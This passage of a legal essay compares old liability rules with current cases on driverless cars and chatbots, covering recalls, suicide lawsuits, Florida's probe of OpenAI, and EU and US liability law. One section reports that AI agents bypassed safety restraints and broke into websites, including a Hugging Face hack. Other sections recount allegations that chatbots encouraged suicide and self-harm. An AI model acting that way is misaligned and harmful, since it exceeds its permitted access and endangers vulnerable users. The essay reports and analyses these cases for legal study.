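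Cruise later paid $112,500 to a state regulator, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 to resolve a federal criminal charge of submitting a false report. These payments total about $2.1 million, much less than the $8 million or more that the company reportedly paid the injured woman.

Losing its permits probably hurt Cruise more than the fines did. The suspension resembled the old practice of taking away the thing that did the harm, except that California stopped the whole fleet, and only until Cruise could show that the cars were safe. General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024, citing cost and competition.

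### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and badly injured him.

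McGee settled with the victims, and their case against Tesla went to trial. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, partly because he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury valued the victims' losses at about $129 million. In Florida each wrongdoer normally pays only its own share, so Tesla owed $42.6 million of that amount, and the victims could not collect McGee's two-thirds from it. The jury also awarded $200 million in *punitive damages*, which are meant to punish the defendant.

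In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), last updated in July, lists the case as pending.

Two groups have filed briefs on Tesla's side. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing bad enough to deserve punishment, and points out that the jury put most of the responsibility on the driver. The second point is weak because a share of fault measures how much someone contributed to one crash, while punitive damages depend on how badly the defendant behaved. A company with a third of the fault for one crash might have taken the same risk with every car it sold. The other brief, from the Chamber, objects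 to making manufacturers liable for leaving out safety features that are not standard in the industry. If the appeal judges agree with the Chamber, a manufacturer will have less reason to be safer than its competitors.

A court could also reduce the amount without reversing the verdict. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, discusses a cap that limits punitive damages to three times the compensation. If a court calculated the cap from Tesla's share of the compensation, the $200 million in punitive damages would fall to about $128 million. If it used the victims' whole loss, the cap would be $387 million and the punitive damages would stay the same.

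Cases of this kind depend heavily on what the car recorded. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old grandmother. Federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot. This finding makes Tesla much easier to defend, but *Benavides* suggests that a jury may still hold the company partly responsible if jurors think the system encouraged drivers to stop paying attention.

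### One fault in every car

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. In spring 2026 its cars repeatedly drove into closed sections of freeway. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that cars entered construction zones in Phoenix six times in April. On 18 May seven more cars drove between the cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

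Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents, and on 8 June it decided to recall the driving system in 3,871 cars. According to the recall report, all of those cars had the defect. At most thirteen of them, or about one in three hundred, were involved in the incidents listed in the report, but the others could make the same mistake in the same place because they ran the same software.

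A court that orders a dog destroyed removes one dangerous animal, whereas a recall treats a fault in one vehicle as a fault in all of them, usually without destroying any. Waymo began sending out new software on 16 June, and by 29 June every car that could drive itself had it. An update that contained a new fault would reach as many cars just as quickly.

A recall also does not require anyone to decide which car was to blame. The manufacturer normally investigates its own product, although NHTSA can order a recall if the manufacturer refuses. Waymo is both the maker and the keeper of the affected cars. Because it owns all of them, it did not have to notify other owners or wait for them to install anything.

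Recalls can also fail to fix the problem. In autumn 2025 NHTSA began investigating reports that Waymo's cars were driving past stopped school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how the cars would stop for a bus and then set off again while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo updated the software on 17 November, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents later that month, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

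The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November an NHTSA official wrote to the company, citing nineteen incidents in Austin and asking whether it had stopped operating during those hours or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Under a rule based on known danger, Waymo could hardly have claimed ignorance after that letter, just as an ox's owner in Eshnunna could not after being warned.

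Almost a year later, NHTSA opened a new investigation into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the fix had worked. Most of the violations had happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That is some evidence of improvement, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited.

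### A child in Santa Monica and a man in Dallas

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported minor injuries. The company said its car had braked from about 17 miles an hour to less than 6 before the impact. Using a computer model, it estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour.

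If those figures are right, the car reacted very well. But NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the federal investigation five days later, focuses on whether the car was cautious enough, given that it was drop-off time and other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. A careful human driver might have been going at 10 miles an hour before the child appeared. Waymo's comparison doesn't account for this if it assumes that the human driver approaches at the same speed as the car. Investigators also planned to examine what the car did after the impact, the stage at which Cruise's car had done much of its harm.

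CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that, according to police, an SUV in Dallas hit a man late on 7 August and threw him into a Waymo car in the opposite lane. Because the SUV hit him first, the case against its driver looks much stronger than any case against Waymo, unless the Waymo car had time to avoid him or made his injuries worse afterwards. Under the old law of deodands, both owners could have lost their vehicles.

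In Dallas, an SUV struck a pedestrian and threw him into a Waymo vehicle, and he died (Ardary, 2026, *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo*). The headlines mentioned Waymo even though the SUV hit him first, but Ardary's at least names both vehicles. Counts of deaths "involving" driverless cars will include this one, so they should always be separated by what the automated car did.

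### A cat and several burning cars

On 27 October 2025 a Waymo car ran over KitKat, a cat that lived in a corner shop in San Francisco's Mission District. Neighbours built a shrine, and the story spread around the world. Waymo said that the cat had darted under the car as it pulled away. The New York Times later published security video that showed a woman crouching beside the car and trying to coax the cat out when the car drove off.

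Human drivers often kill cats, and politicians rarely take an interest. After this death, however, the city supervisor Jackie Fielder called for letting voters in each county decide whether to allow driverless cars. She argued that a human driver can at least get out, apologise and be held to account. Some of the anger therefore seems to have been about having nobody to confront, as well as about the cat's death. But many mourners simply missed a popular animal, and some people had opposed Waymo before the accident. The public's demands were mostly about the company's permission to operate, and there was little interest in punishing that particular car.

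In June 2025, during protests in Los Angeles against federal immigration raids, people set fire to at least five Waymo cars. There is little evidence that this was revenge on machines, comparable to the hanging of a pig. The protest was about immigration, as was much of the graffiti on the cars, and nobody had accused these cars of hurting anyone. Some people may have disliked technology companies or worried that police would use the cars' cameras. Others may have wanted a barricade or a spectacular fire, and the empty taxis had no drivers to defend them. Waymo said it did not believe anyone had deliberately targeted its cars.

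### Injuries per mile

None of these incidents shows how dangerous driverless cars are compared with human drivers. The best published comparison is probably *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025), which compares Waymo's driverless trips up to January 2025 with estimates of how often human drivers crash in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians.

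Waymo employees wrote the study, but it appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and relies partly on crash reports that the company must file with NHTSA. The figures for human drivers are harder to establish because people do not report every minor crash, and researchers have to estimate how many are missing. Underreporting matters less for serious injuries, which are harder to hide. Moderate errors in these estimates could not account for a difference of 85%.

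Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion about whether Waymo's cars are safer than average. The United States has roughly 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver, which would mean about 1.6 deaths at the national rate. A fleet as dangerous as the average would still have about a one-in-five chance of driving that far without a death.

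A good overall safety record can also hide a specific fault. The comparison covers ordinary streets, so it doesn't measure how the cars perform in freeway construction zones, and a car that rarely hits anyone may still be unusually likely to drive past a stopped school bus. NHTSA can reasonably demand a recall from a company whose cars are safer overall than human drivers. Taking all the cars off the road would be much harder to justify, because some of the people who switched to ordinary cars would be hurt.

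### Who pays under the new statutes

Most of these victims had to rely on settlements or on proving fault. Britain chose a different rule before it had any driverless taxis. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the people injured, who do not have to prove that the software was defective or that anyone was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was legally responsible.

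| What went wrong while the car drove itself | Who pays an injured pedestrian | Who may bear the cost in the end |
|---|---|---|
| The software was defective | Insurer | Manufacturer |
| The owner ignored an update he knew was critical to safety | Insurer | Owner, if the policy allows it |
| The pedestrian was partly careless | Insurer, but with a reduction | Insurer and pedestrian |
| Nobody did anything wrong | Insurer | Insurer |

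For the pedestrian, this is close to strict liability with a guarantee that someone can pay. It also leaves any dispute over the software to the insurer and the manufacturer, which can both afford experts. But if insurers can neither prove a defect nor charge more for dangerous models, owners pay for the manufacturer's mistakes through their premiums.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals mainly with who is responsible for the driving. Every self-driving vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, normally the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. The person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself, but must take over when the car properly signals for it. The entity commits a crime if it withholds important safety information or gives false information, and the penalties are heavier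 if someone dies or is seriously injured. This rule covers the sort of report Cruise gave NHTSA.

Neither Act would have helped much in Tempe or Key Largo. The 2024 Act protects the person in the driver's seat only if the government has authorised the car to drive without anyone watching the road. Vasquez was supervising a test, and McGee was using a system that required him to pay attention. But the Act does restrict marketing that could make drivers think a car can drive itself when it cannot, and one complaint about Autopilot was that its marketing did this. Both Acts are largely untested, since the government planned to bring the full system into force only in the second half of 2027.

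Texas has a much narrower rule. Under a law passed in 2017, the owner of an automated driving system counts as the vehicle's operator whenever the system is on, even if the owner is not in the car. Police in Austin can therefore cite Waymo when one of its cars illegally passes a school bus. But the law applies only to traffic offences and does not determine who compensates a victim. If the family of the man killed in Dallas sued Waymo, they would normally have to prove negligence or a defect. In Britain they would need to show only that the Waymo car had partly caused his death, though even that could be difficult because another vehicle had thrown him into its path.

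## Deaths linked to chatbots, and the rules courts and legislatures are choosing

Unlike a driverless car, which injures people by hitting them, a chatbot produces only words. When someone dies after using one, a person, often the victim, has acted on what it wrote. This situation never arose under the old rules on oxen and dogs. A family that sues must show that the words contributed to the death, and the company can argue that the user made a free choice or that the US Constitution protects the words as speech.

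### The first two cases

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Orlando, Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google, their former employer. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* she alleged that the app made users emotionally dependent on it, drew her son into sexual conversations and did too little when he talked about suicide. Her lawyers pleaded defective design and failure to warn, each as both strict liability and negligence.

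In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product where the complaint concerned how it worked, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not where it concerned ideas the chatbot expressed. She also let Garcia pursue Google for helping Character Technologies, a claim that depended on what Google knew. According to the complaint, Google had refused to release an earlier chatbot by the same engineers over safety concerns. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026. Conway's ruling assumed the allegations were true, as rulings at that stage do, and no jury ever heard them, so the case did not establish whether they were.

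Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. That August, his parents sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in *Raine v. OpenAI*, using the same theories of design defect, failure to warn and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI's own monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, yet the conversations continued. In October 2025, they added a claim that OpenAI had weakened its safeguards on suicide in the year before he died.

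OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It replied that Adam had thought about suicide for years before he used the program, that ChatGPT had urged him more than a hundred times to seek help, and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards. Google responded similarly to a suit over the suicide of a Florida man, saying that its Gemini chatbot had referred him to a crisis hotline "many times", according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*. Such referrals help both sides, because they show that the company had built a safeguard but also that the system repeatedly detected the danger and continued the conversation.

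### Thirty-three lawsuits

In November 2025, families and users filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California, four of them over suicides. By June 2026, more than twenty were pending against the company, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). By December, San Francisco judge Ethan Schulman was coordinating 33 suits, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Focal News, 2026).

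One of the newest suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. He had used ChatGPT since 2023, mostly for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. The suit alleges that after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, the chatbot acted as a philosophy mentor and led him, unprompted, to the view that life was suffering. When he asked whether he should kill himself, it allegedly neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) stress that he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no cause in his family or emotional life. If true, this would prevent OpenAI from repeating the answer it gave in *Raine*.

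The same lawyers filed suits for two users, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who survived what the complaints call AI-induced psychosis. The claims across the three cases include product liability, negligence, invasion of privacy, wrongful death, manslaughter and deliberately encouraging suicide. Manslaughter and encouraging suicide are names of crimes, but the families are suing for money in civil court, where they do not have to prove these claims beyond reasonable doubt.

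On 27 October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a woman with epilepsy, sued OpenAI over her death earlier that year, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for coming off the medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). No court has yet tested whether stopping the medicine contributed to her death (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026).

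### A product, a service or a book

OpenAI has argued in the coordinated cases that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside product liability law. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, a 1978 ruling by California's highest court, once a victim shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. If ChatGPT is a service, the families must instead prove that OpenAI was careless.

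Judges' reasons for inventing modern product liability fit ChatGPT fairly well, since hundreds of millions of strangers use the same program and cannot see how OpenAI developed it. But every conversation is different, and Bowen Wan's family complains that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence. Both points make ChatGPT sound more like a service, and a patient who sues a doctor over bad advice normally has to prove negligence.

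A chatbot's answers also resemble the contents of a book. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to pick wild ones, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that product liability does not cover the ideas in a book. OpenAI could make the same argument about a schedule for reducing medicine. The comparison is imperfect because the encyclopedia gave every reader the same text, not a plan worked out for one of them.

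Conway's distinction between how an app works and what it expresses is sensible for age checks or parental controls, but much harder to apply to Mathias Habib's case. His family objects to what ChatGPT wrote about death, which looks like a complaint about ideas, but also to a model that OpenAI had trained to keep him engaged, which looks like a complaint about design. A large language model's training produces the ideas it expresses, so a court that excludes everything the chatbot wrote would exclude most of the evidence of how it was designed.

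Free speech raises the same problem. Character Technologies argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words, whoever or whatever produced them. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights but at that stage was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech. In October 2026, a widow whose husband died in the shooting at Florida State University argued in federal court that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports.

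An older case suggests that the answer may depend on what the defendant knew. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a murderer had followed a manual for contract killers, and the victims' relatives sued its publisher. A federal appeals court refused to protect the publisher, which had conceded for the purposes of the case that it intended to help criminals. OpenAI has made no such concession, and a general-purpose chatbot is very different from a manual for murder.

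### What the company knew

None of the families has to prove that a company knew of the danger to win compensation for a defective design. Their lawyers plead knowledge anyway because it helps with other claims and with punitive damages. Negligence depends on what a careful company could have foreseen. In California, even strict liability for failure to warn covers only dangers that scientists knew about or could have discovered at the time. Punitive damages require proof of something like conscious disregard for other people's safety.

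Some of the alleged knowledge is general. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general, who sued OpenAI separately on 14 October 2026, rely on whistleblowers and internal critics to argue that the company should have known its products were dangerous. OpenAI itself estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. After publishing that estimate, the company could hardly call such conversations unforeseeable.

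Other allegations concern a particular user. In February 2026 an attacker in British Columbia killed eight people and injured dozens. OpenAI had banned the alleged shooter's account months earlier, but the user opened another. Michigan Public cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's systems had flagged posts from the first account and that employees considered alerting the police, but the company decided not to. The family of a critically wounded victim is suing. If the report is accurate, OpenAI had a warning about this user, which is far stronger than knowing that some users are dangerous. The case resembles the Roman rule on a master who knew what his slave was about to do and could have stopped it, although OpenAI had no power over the attacker beyond closing the account.

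The families still have to show that OpenAI had a duty to act on what it knew. American law does not normally require anyone to prevent a stranger's crime. California's highest court made an exception in *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976) for psychotherapists whose patients seriously threaten an identifiable person. A company that reported every violent conversation would overwhelm the police with false alarms and expose novelists and frightened people to investigation. But employees had apparently singled out this account as unusually worrying, so a duty to report could be limited to such cases.

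In *Raine*, software produced the flags, and a court may have to decide whether OpenAI "knew" what they recorded if no employee read them. The case of the stable hand who knew the mule was vicious raised a similar question. The *Animals Act 1971*, which counts such an employee's knowledge against the keeper, is a better model for chatbots than the New York ruling, because a company that installs a detector for suicidal messages should not be better off if nobody reads its output.

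### Would it have happened anyway?

So many people use chatbots that some would have died by suicide whatever they had read. At the world average of about nine suicides per 100,000 people a year, a population of 800 million would have about 72,000. Someone's use of ChatGPT before dying is therefore very weak evidence that it played any part. The families' best evidence is the transcripts, which can show whether the chatbot introduced the idea of suicide, argued against getting help or supplied something the user could not easily have found elsewhere.

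Courts traditionally treated suicide as a free act that broke the chain of causation, unless the defendant had custody of the victim or had driven him to it. That rule is the best defence in cases like *Raine*, especially where the user was already ill. It is weaker where the user was a child, and weaker still if the transcript shows that the product influenced the state of mind that led to the death.

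The misuse defence has a similar limit. Product law generally expects manufacturers to allow for foreseeable misuse, and a distressed teenager who ignores the terms of use is about as foreseeable as a child who opens a medicine bottle. The defence doesn't work against strangers. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, sued OpenAI and Microsoft after her son killed her and himself. The estate alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his paranoid beliefs about her. She had not agreed to any terms of use or misused anything, and was in much the same position as a passer-by gored in the street.

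### Florida investigates a chatbot

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University in Tallahassee and wounded five or six others (reports differ). A year later Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced that chat logs showed that the accused man, Phoenix Ikner, had asked ChatGPT what gun and ammunition to use and when the most people would be on campus. Prosecutors opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI. Uthmeier said, "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder" (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026).

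OpenAI replied that it was not responsible for the crime. Its spokeswoman described ChatGPT's answers as "factual responses" containing information widely available in public sources, and denied that the chatbot had encouraged anything illegal (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*). The company had also given the police information about the account after the shooting.

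Uthmeier relied on a Florida rule under which anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it. But prosecutors also have to prove that the helper intended the crime to happen. A shop assistant who tells a customer which ammunition fits his gun isn't guilty of murder if she has no idea what he is planning. Whether a person in ChatGPT's place would face charges therefore depends on what that person would have understood from the whole conversation, and Uthmeier assumed the answer in his remark.

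Although Uthmeier spoke publicly of a murderous chatbot, his investigators focused on the company and its employees. They subpoenaed OpenAI for its policies and training materials on threats, its organisation charts and a list of the employees working on ChatGPT. Uthmeier told reporters that they would look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what", and admitted that he was not sure the company had committed a crime.

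On 1 June 2026 Florida also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in Highlands County, in what it called the first such lawsuit by any state. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) opens with a screenshot of ChatGPT's policy on parental controls, according to Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026), and its first numbered paragraph reads "Not so." Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of releasing ChatGPT while knowing it was harmful. The state's claims include negligence, breach of product liability law, deceptive trade practices and public nuisance, a claim for harm to the community as a whole.

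The eight other states that sued in October also allege deception. Their main claim is that OpenAI told parents and the public that its products were safe when they were not. A state can try to prove that without proving that ChatGPT caused any one person's death, and without a bereaved family that has the money and stamina to sue. In England, an inquest jury could likewise impose a deodand without the family having to sue, until lawsuits by relatives replaced that power in 1846.

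In early September Uthmeier proposed new laws imposing criminal penalties on technology companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to WFSU's *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). The proposal suggests that he doubts existing law applies to OpenAI. The new laws would add little if prosecutors still had to prove that somebody at the company knew about the crime. Without that requirement, a company could be guilty whenever a criminal got useful answers from its chatbot, much as a British dog owner can be guilty without knowing that his dog might attack.

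A federal judge sent the state's lawsuit back to the Florida courts that month (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The ruling decided only which court would hear the case. On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Headlines described the request as a halt to ChatGPT's development, omitting the condition about guardrails. OpenAI replied that it was willing to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". The court does not appear to have ruled on the request by early December, and no charges against OpenAI have been reported.

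Victims of the shooting have sued separately. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that in September OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss one woman's case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. An ox's owner whom nobody had warned about the animal would have the same defence. The defence is more convincing here than it would be in the British Columbia case, because there is no public evidence that OpenAI's employees had noticed Ikner's account before the attack.

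### When a company publishes its own warnings

Much of Florida's request for an injunction concerned hacking, not violence or suicide. According to Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, the request cites OpenAI's own accounts of models that bypassed safety restraints, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It also cites attempts to break into US government websites and an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian health department site. Some of these intrusions happened without OpenAI's knowledge, according to Sutton (2026), in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*. The eight states also cite OpenAI's admissions, and Iowa has a separate claim about how the company tests agents.

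Under a rule based on known danger, these disclosures could end any free bite for agents that break into computers. A company that has published a report on its own agent's break-in has in effect given itself the warning that ward authorities in Eshnunna gave the owner of a dangerous ox. If a similar agent later shuts down a hospital's computers, the company will find it very hard to argue that nobody could have expected it.

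However, the notice covers only the danger disclosed. An agent that breaks into websites while completing a task does not show that a chatbot will encourage a child to harm himself, so the disclosures are weak support for keeping ChatGPT away from minors but much better support for restricting the development of new agents. The request also cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. That number alone proves little, because most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm.

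Treating disclosures as notice may discourage companies from making them, just as the knowledge rule discourages keepers from testing their animals. To avoid a similar problem, American courts usually bar victims from using repairs made after an accident to prove that the product was defective, because manufacturers might otherwise delay repairs. Many courts do not extend this protection to reports on what went wrong. Legislatures could protect prompt disclosures in the same way, or require every developer to report incidents so that none gains by staying silent. Strict liability would also remove much of the problem.

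### Four attempts at a rule

Legislators have mostly worked from product liability and negligence rather than choosing whether to treat AI as a wolf or a dog.

| Law or proposal | Basis of liability | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | None of its own; it removes a defence to other claims | In force since January 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Strict, if the product was defective | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
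| EU AI Liability Directive | Fault | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| US AI LEAD Act | Negligence for some claims, strict for others | Bill introduced in September 2025 |

Under AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This rules out the kind of leniency that some scholars see in Eshnunna's law on oxen. The Act also closes part of Matthias's responsibility gap, because a company can no longer defend itself by saying that the machine acted independently.

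The Act may have little practical effect, because it preserves every other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. A developer that may not argue that the AI acted by itself can still argue, often on the same facts, that nobody could have foreseen what the AI would do. That argument may be enough to win a negligence case, but it should matter less in a strict liability case for a defective design. The Act's value to victims in California therefore depends partly on whether courts decide that chatbots are products.

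California passed a second law at the same time, SB 243, which covers companion chatbots. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and an injured user can sue over a violation. The law is closer to fault than to strict liability, because an operator that follows the rules owes nothing under it when a user dies.

### The European directives

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or the company's computers. Manufacturers must compensate people for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and some damage to property and data. Victims must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, but not that the manufacturer was careless or knew of the defect. When deciding whether a product is defective,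 courts must consider its foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users, and the effect of any ability to keep learning.

Suppose a chatbot released in 2027 tells a patient in Lyon to stop taking her heart medicine, and she dies. Her family can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective. If the company complies, but the evidence is so technical that the family would have excessive difficulty proving their case, they need only show that a defect, or its connection with the death, is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

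The manufacturer also has a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may remove this defence. It is much harder for a manufacturer to satisfy than a rule based on what the company knew. The court asks what anyone could have discovered, so a manufacturer gains nothing by avoiding tests. The defence also does not cover a known defect that nobody can prevent. It is well known that chatbots sometimes give dangerous advice, so a company could not escape liability just because nobody has found a reliable way to stop them.

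The family in Lyon would face one serious obstacle, because information, such as the contents of e-books, is not a product under the directive's preamble. The company could argue, as the publisher of the mushroom encyclopedia did, that its advice about the medicine was information. The family would reply that they were suing over the software that generated the advice. European courts will have to draw a line between the two, as Conway did in Florida, and the text does not specify exactly where. The directive covers none of the deaths described here, because it does not apply to products already on the market.

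The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have kept national fault rules but made them easier for victims to use. If a victim proved that a company had broken a relevant duty of care and that the AI system's output had caused the harm, courts would often have presumed that the breach had caused the output. The directive would have helped people harmed by careless users of AI as well as by its makers. The Commission decided to withdraw the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims who must prove fault now depend on the different rules of the 27 member states.

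### A federal bill

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the main liability proposal in Congress, the AI LEAD Act, in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products nationwide, which would defeat OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service. People could sue a developer for negligence if it failed to take reasonable care over design or warnings, or under strict liability if it supplied a system in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. The federal government and the states could also sue.

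The bill would also partly settle who counts as the keeper. The developer would normally be responsible, but a business that deploys the system would take on a developer's liability if it substantially modified or deliberately misused it. This resembles holding someone who downloads an open model responsible for the dangers they add. The bill would let states keep stronger protections. But in September 2026 Walker and Lotz still described the federal government as declining to enact guardrails for AI, so for now Judge Schulman and the appeal courts will have to decide whether a chatbot is a product under California law.

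## Punishing the AI itself: proposals, and what authorities do instead

In 2015 Swiss police seized a computer program called Random Darknet Shopper and the things it had bought. The program was part of an art exhibition and received $100 in bitcoin each week to spend on an online marketplace. Its purchases included Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. According to *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019), the authorities later returned the program and everything except the Ecstasy to its creators. Nobody prosecuted the program, but some legal scholars think courts could one day convict a program of a crime.

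### The comparison with corporations

The best-known of these scholars is Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli law professor. In *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, Hallevy (2010) accepts that a human will often be the criminal. Someone who programs an AI system to steal is guilty of theft, just as he would be if he sent a small child to do it. A programmer or user may also be guilty of an offence he did not intend but should have foreseen. More controversially, Hallevy claims that an AI system can itself be guilty if it does what the law forbids and has the mental state the offence requires. He thinks a machine can have that mental state, because under criminal law a defendant must have perceived the relevant facts and pursued an aim, but does not need a conscience.

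Hallevy (2015), in *Liability for Crimes Involving Artificial Intelligence Systems*, concedes that perhaps nobody should impose criminal liability on machines, but maintains that this "odd consequence is inevitable" unless lawmakers change the basic definitions of criminal law. His main precedent is the corporation, which American federal courts have convicted of crimes since the early twentieth century although it has no body or mind.

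In an interview quoted in Afflictor's *I Don't Think That Imprisonment For Robots Would Be Effective*, Hallevy said that any human punishment can be adapted for corporations and robots. A court could delete a program in place of the death penalty, or switch it off for a fixed period in place of imprisonment. He also accepts that liability would bring rights. Corporations can sue people, including their own shareholders, and he told a journalist that AI systems could be treated similarly (Hot Air, *When robots break the law*, 2015).

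Ying Hu, another legal scholar, would limit criminal liability to robots that can make significant moral decisions, communicate those decisions to humans and act without immediate supervision. Some of today's AI agents arguably come close to these conditions, although an agent's explanation of what it did may not be accurate. Giannini, in *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, classes both Hallevy and Hu as "expansionists".

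The comparison with corporations is weakest on how punishment works. A fine takes money from shareholders, who can replace the managers, and the managers know this when they decide whether to break the law. Jerry Kaplan tries to avoid this difficulty in Fortune (2015) by arguing that people, corporations and AI systems all have goals, at least in the context of a crime, and that punishment can work by obstructing those goals. But this deters an agent only if it expects the obstruction and takes it into account when deciding what to do. If a court switches off one copy of a chatbot, the next copy carries on with no memory of the punishment.

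### What a victim might gain

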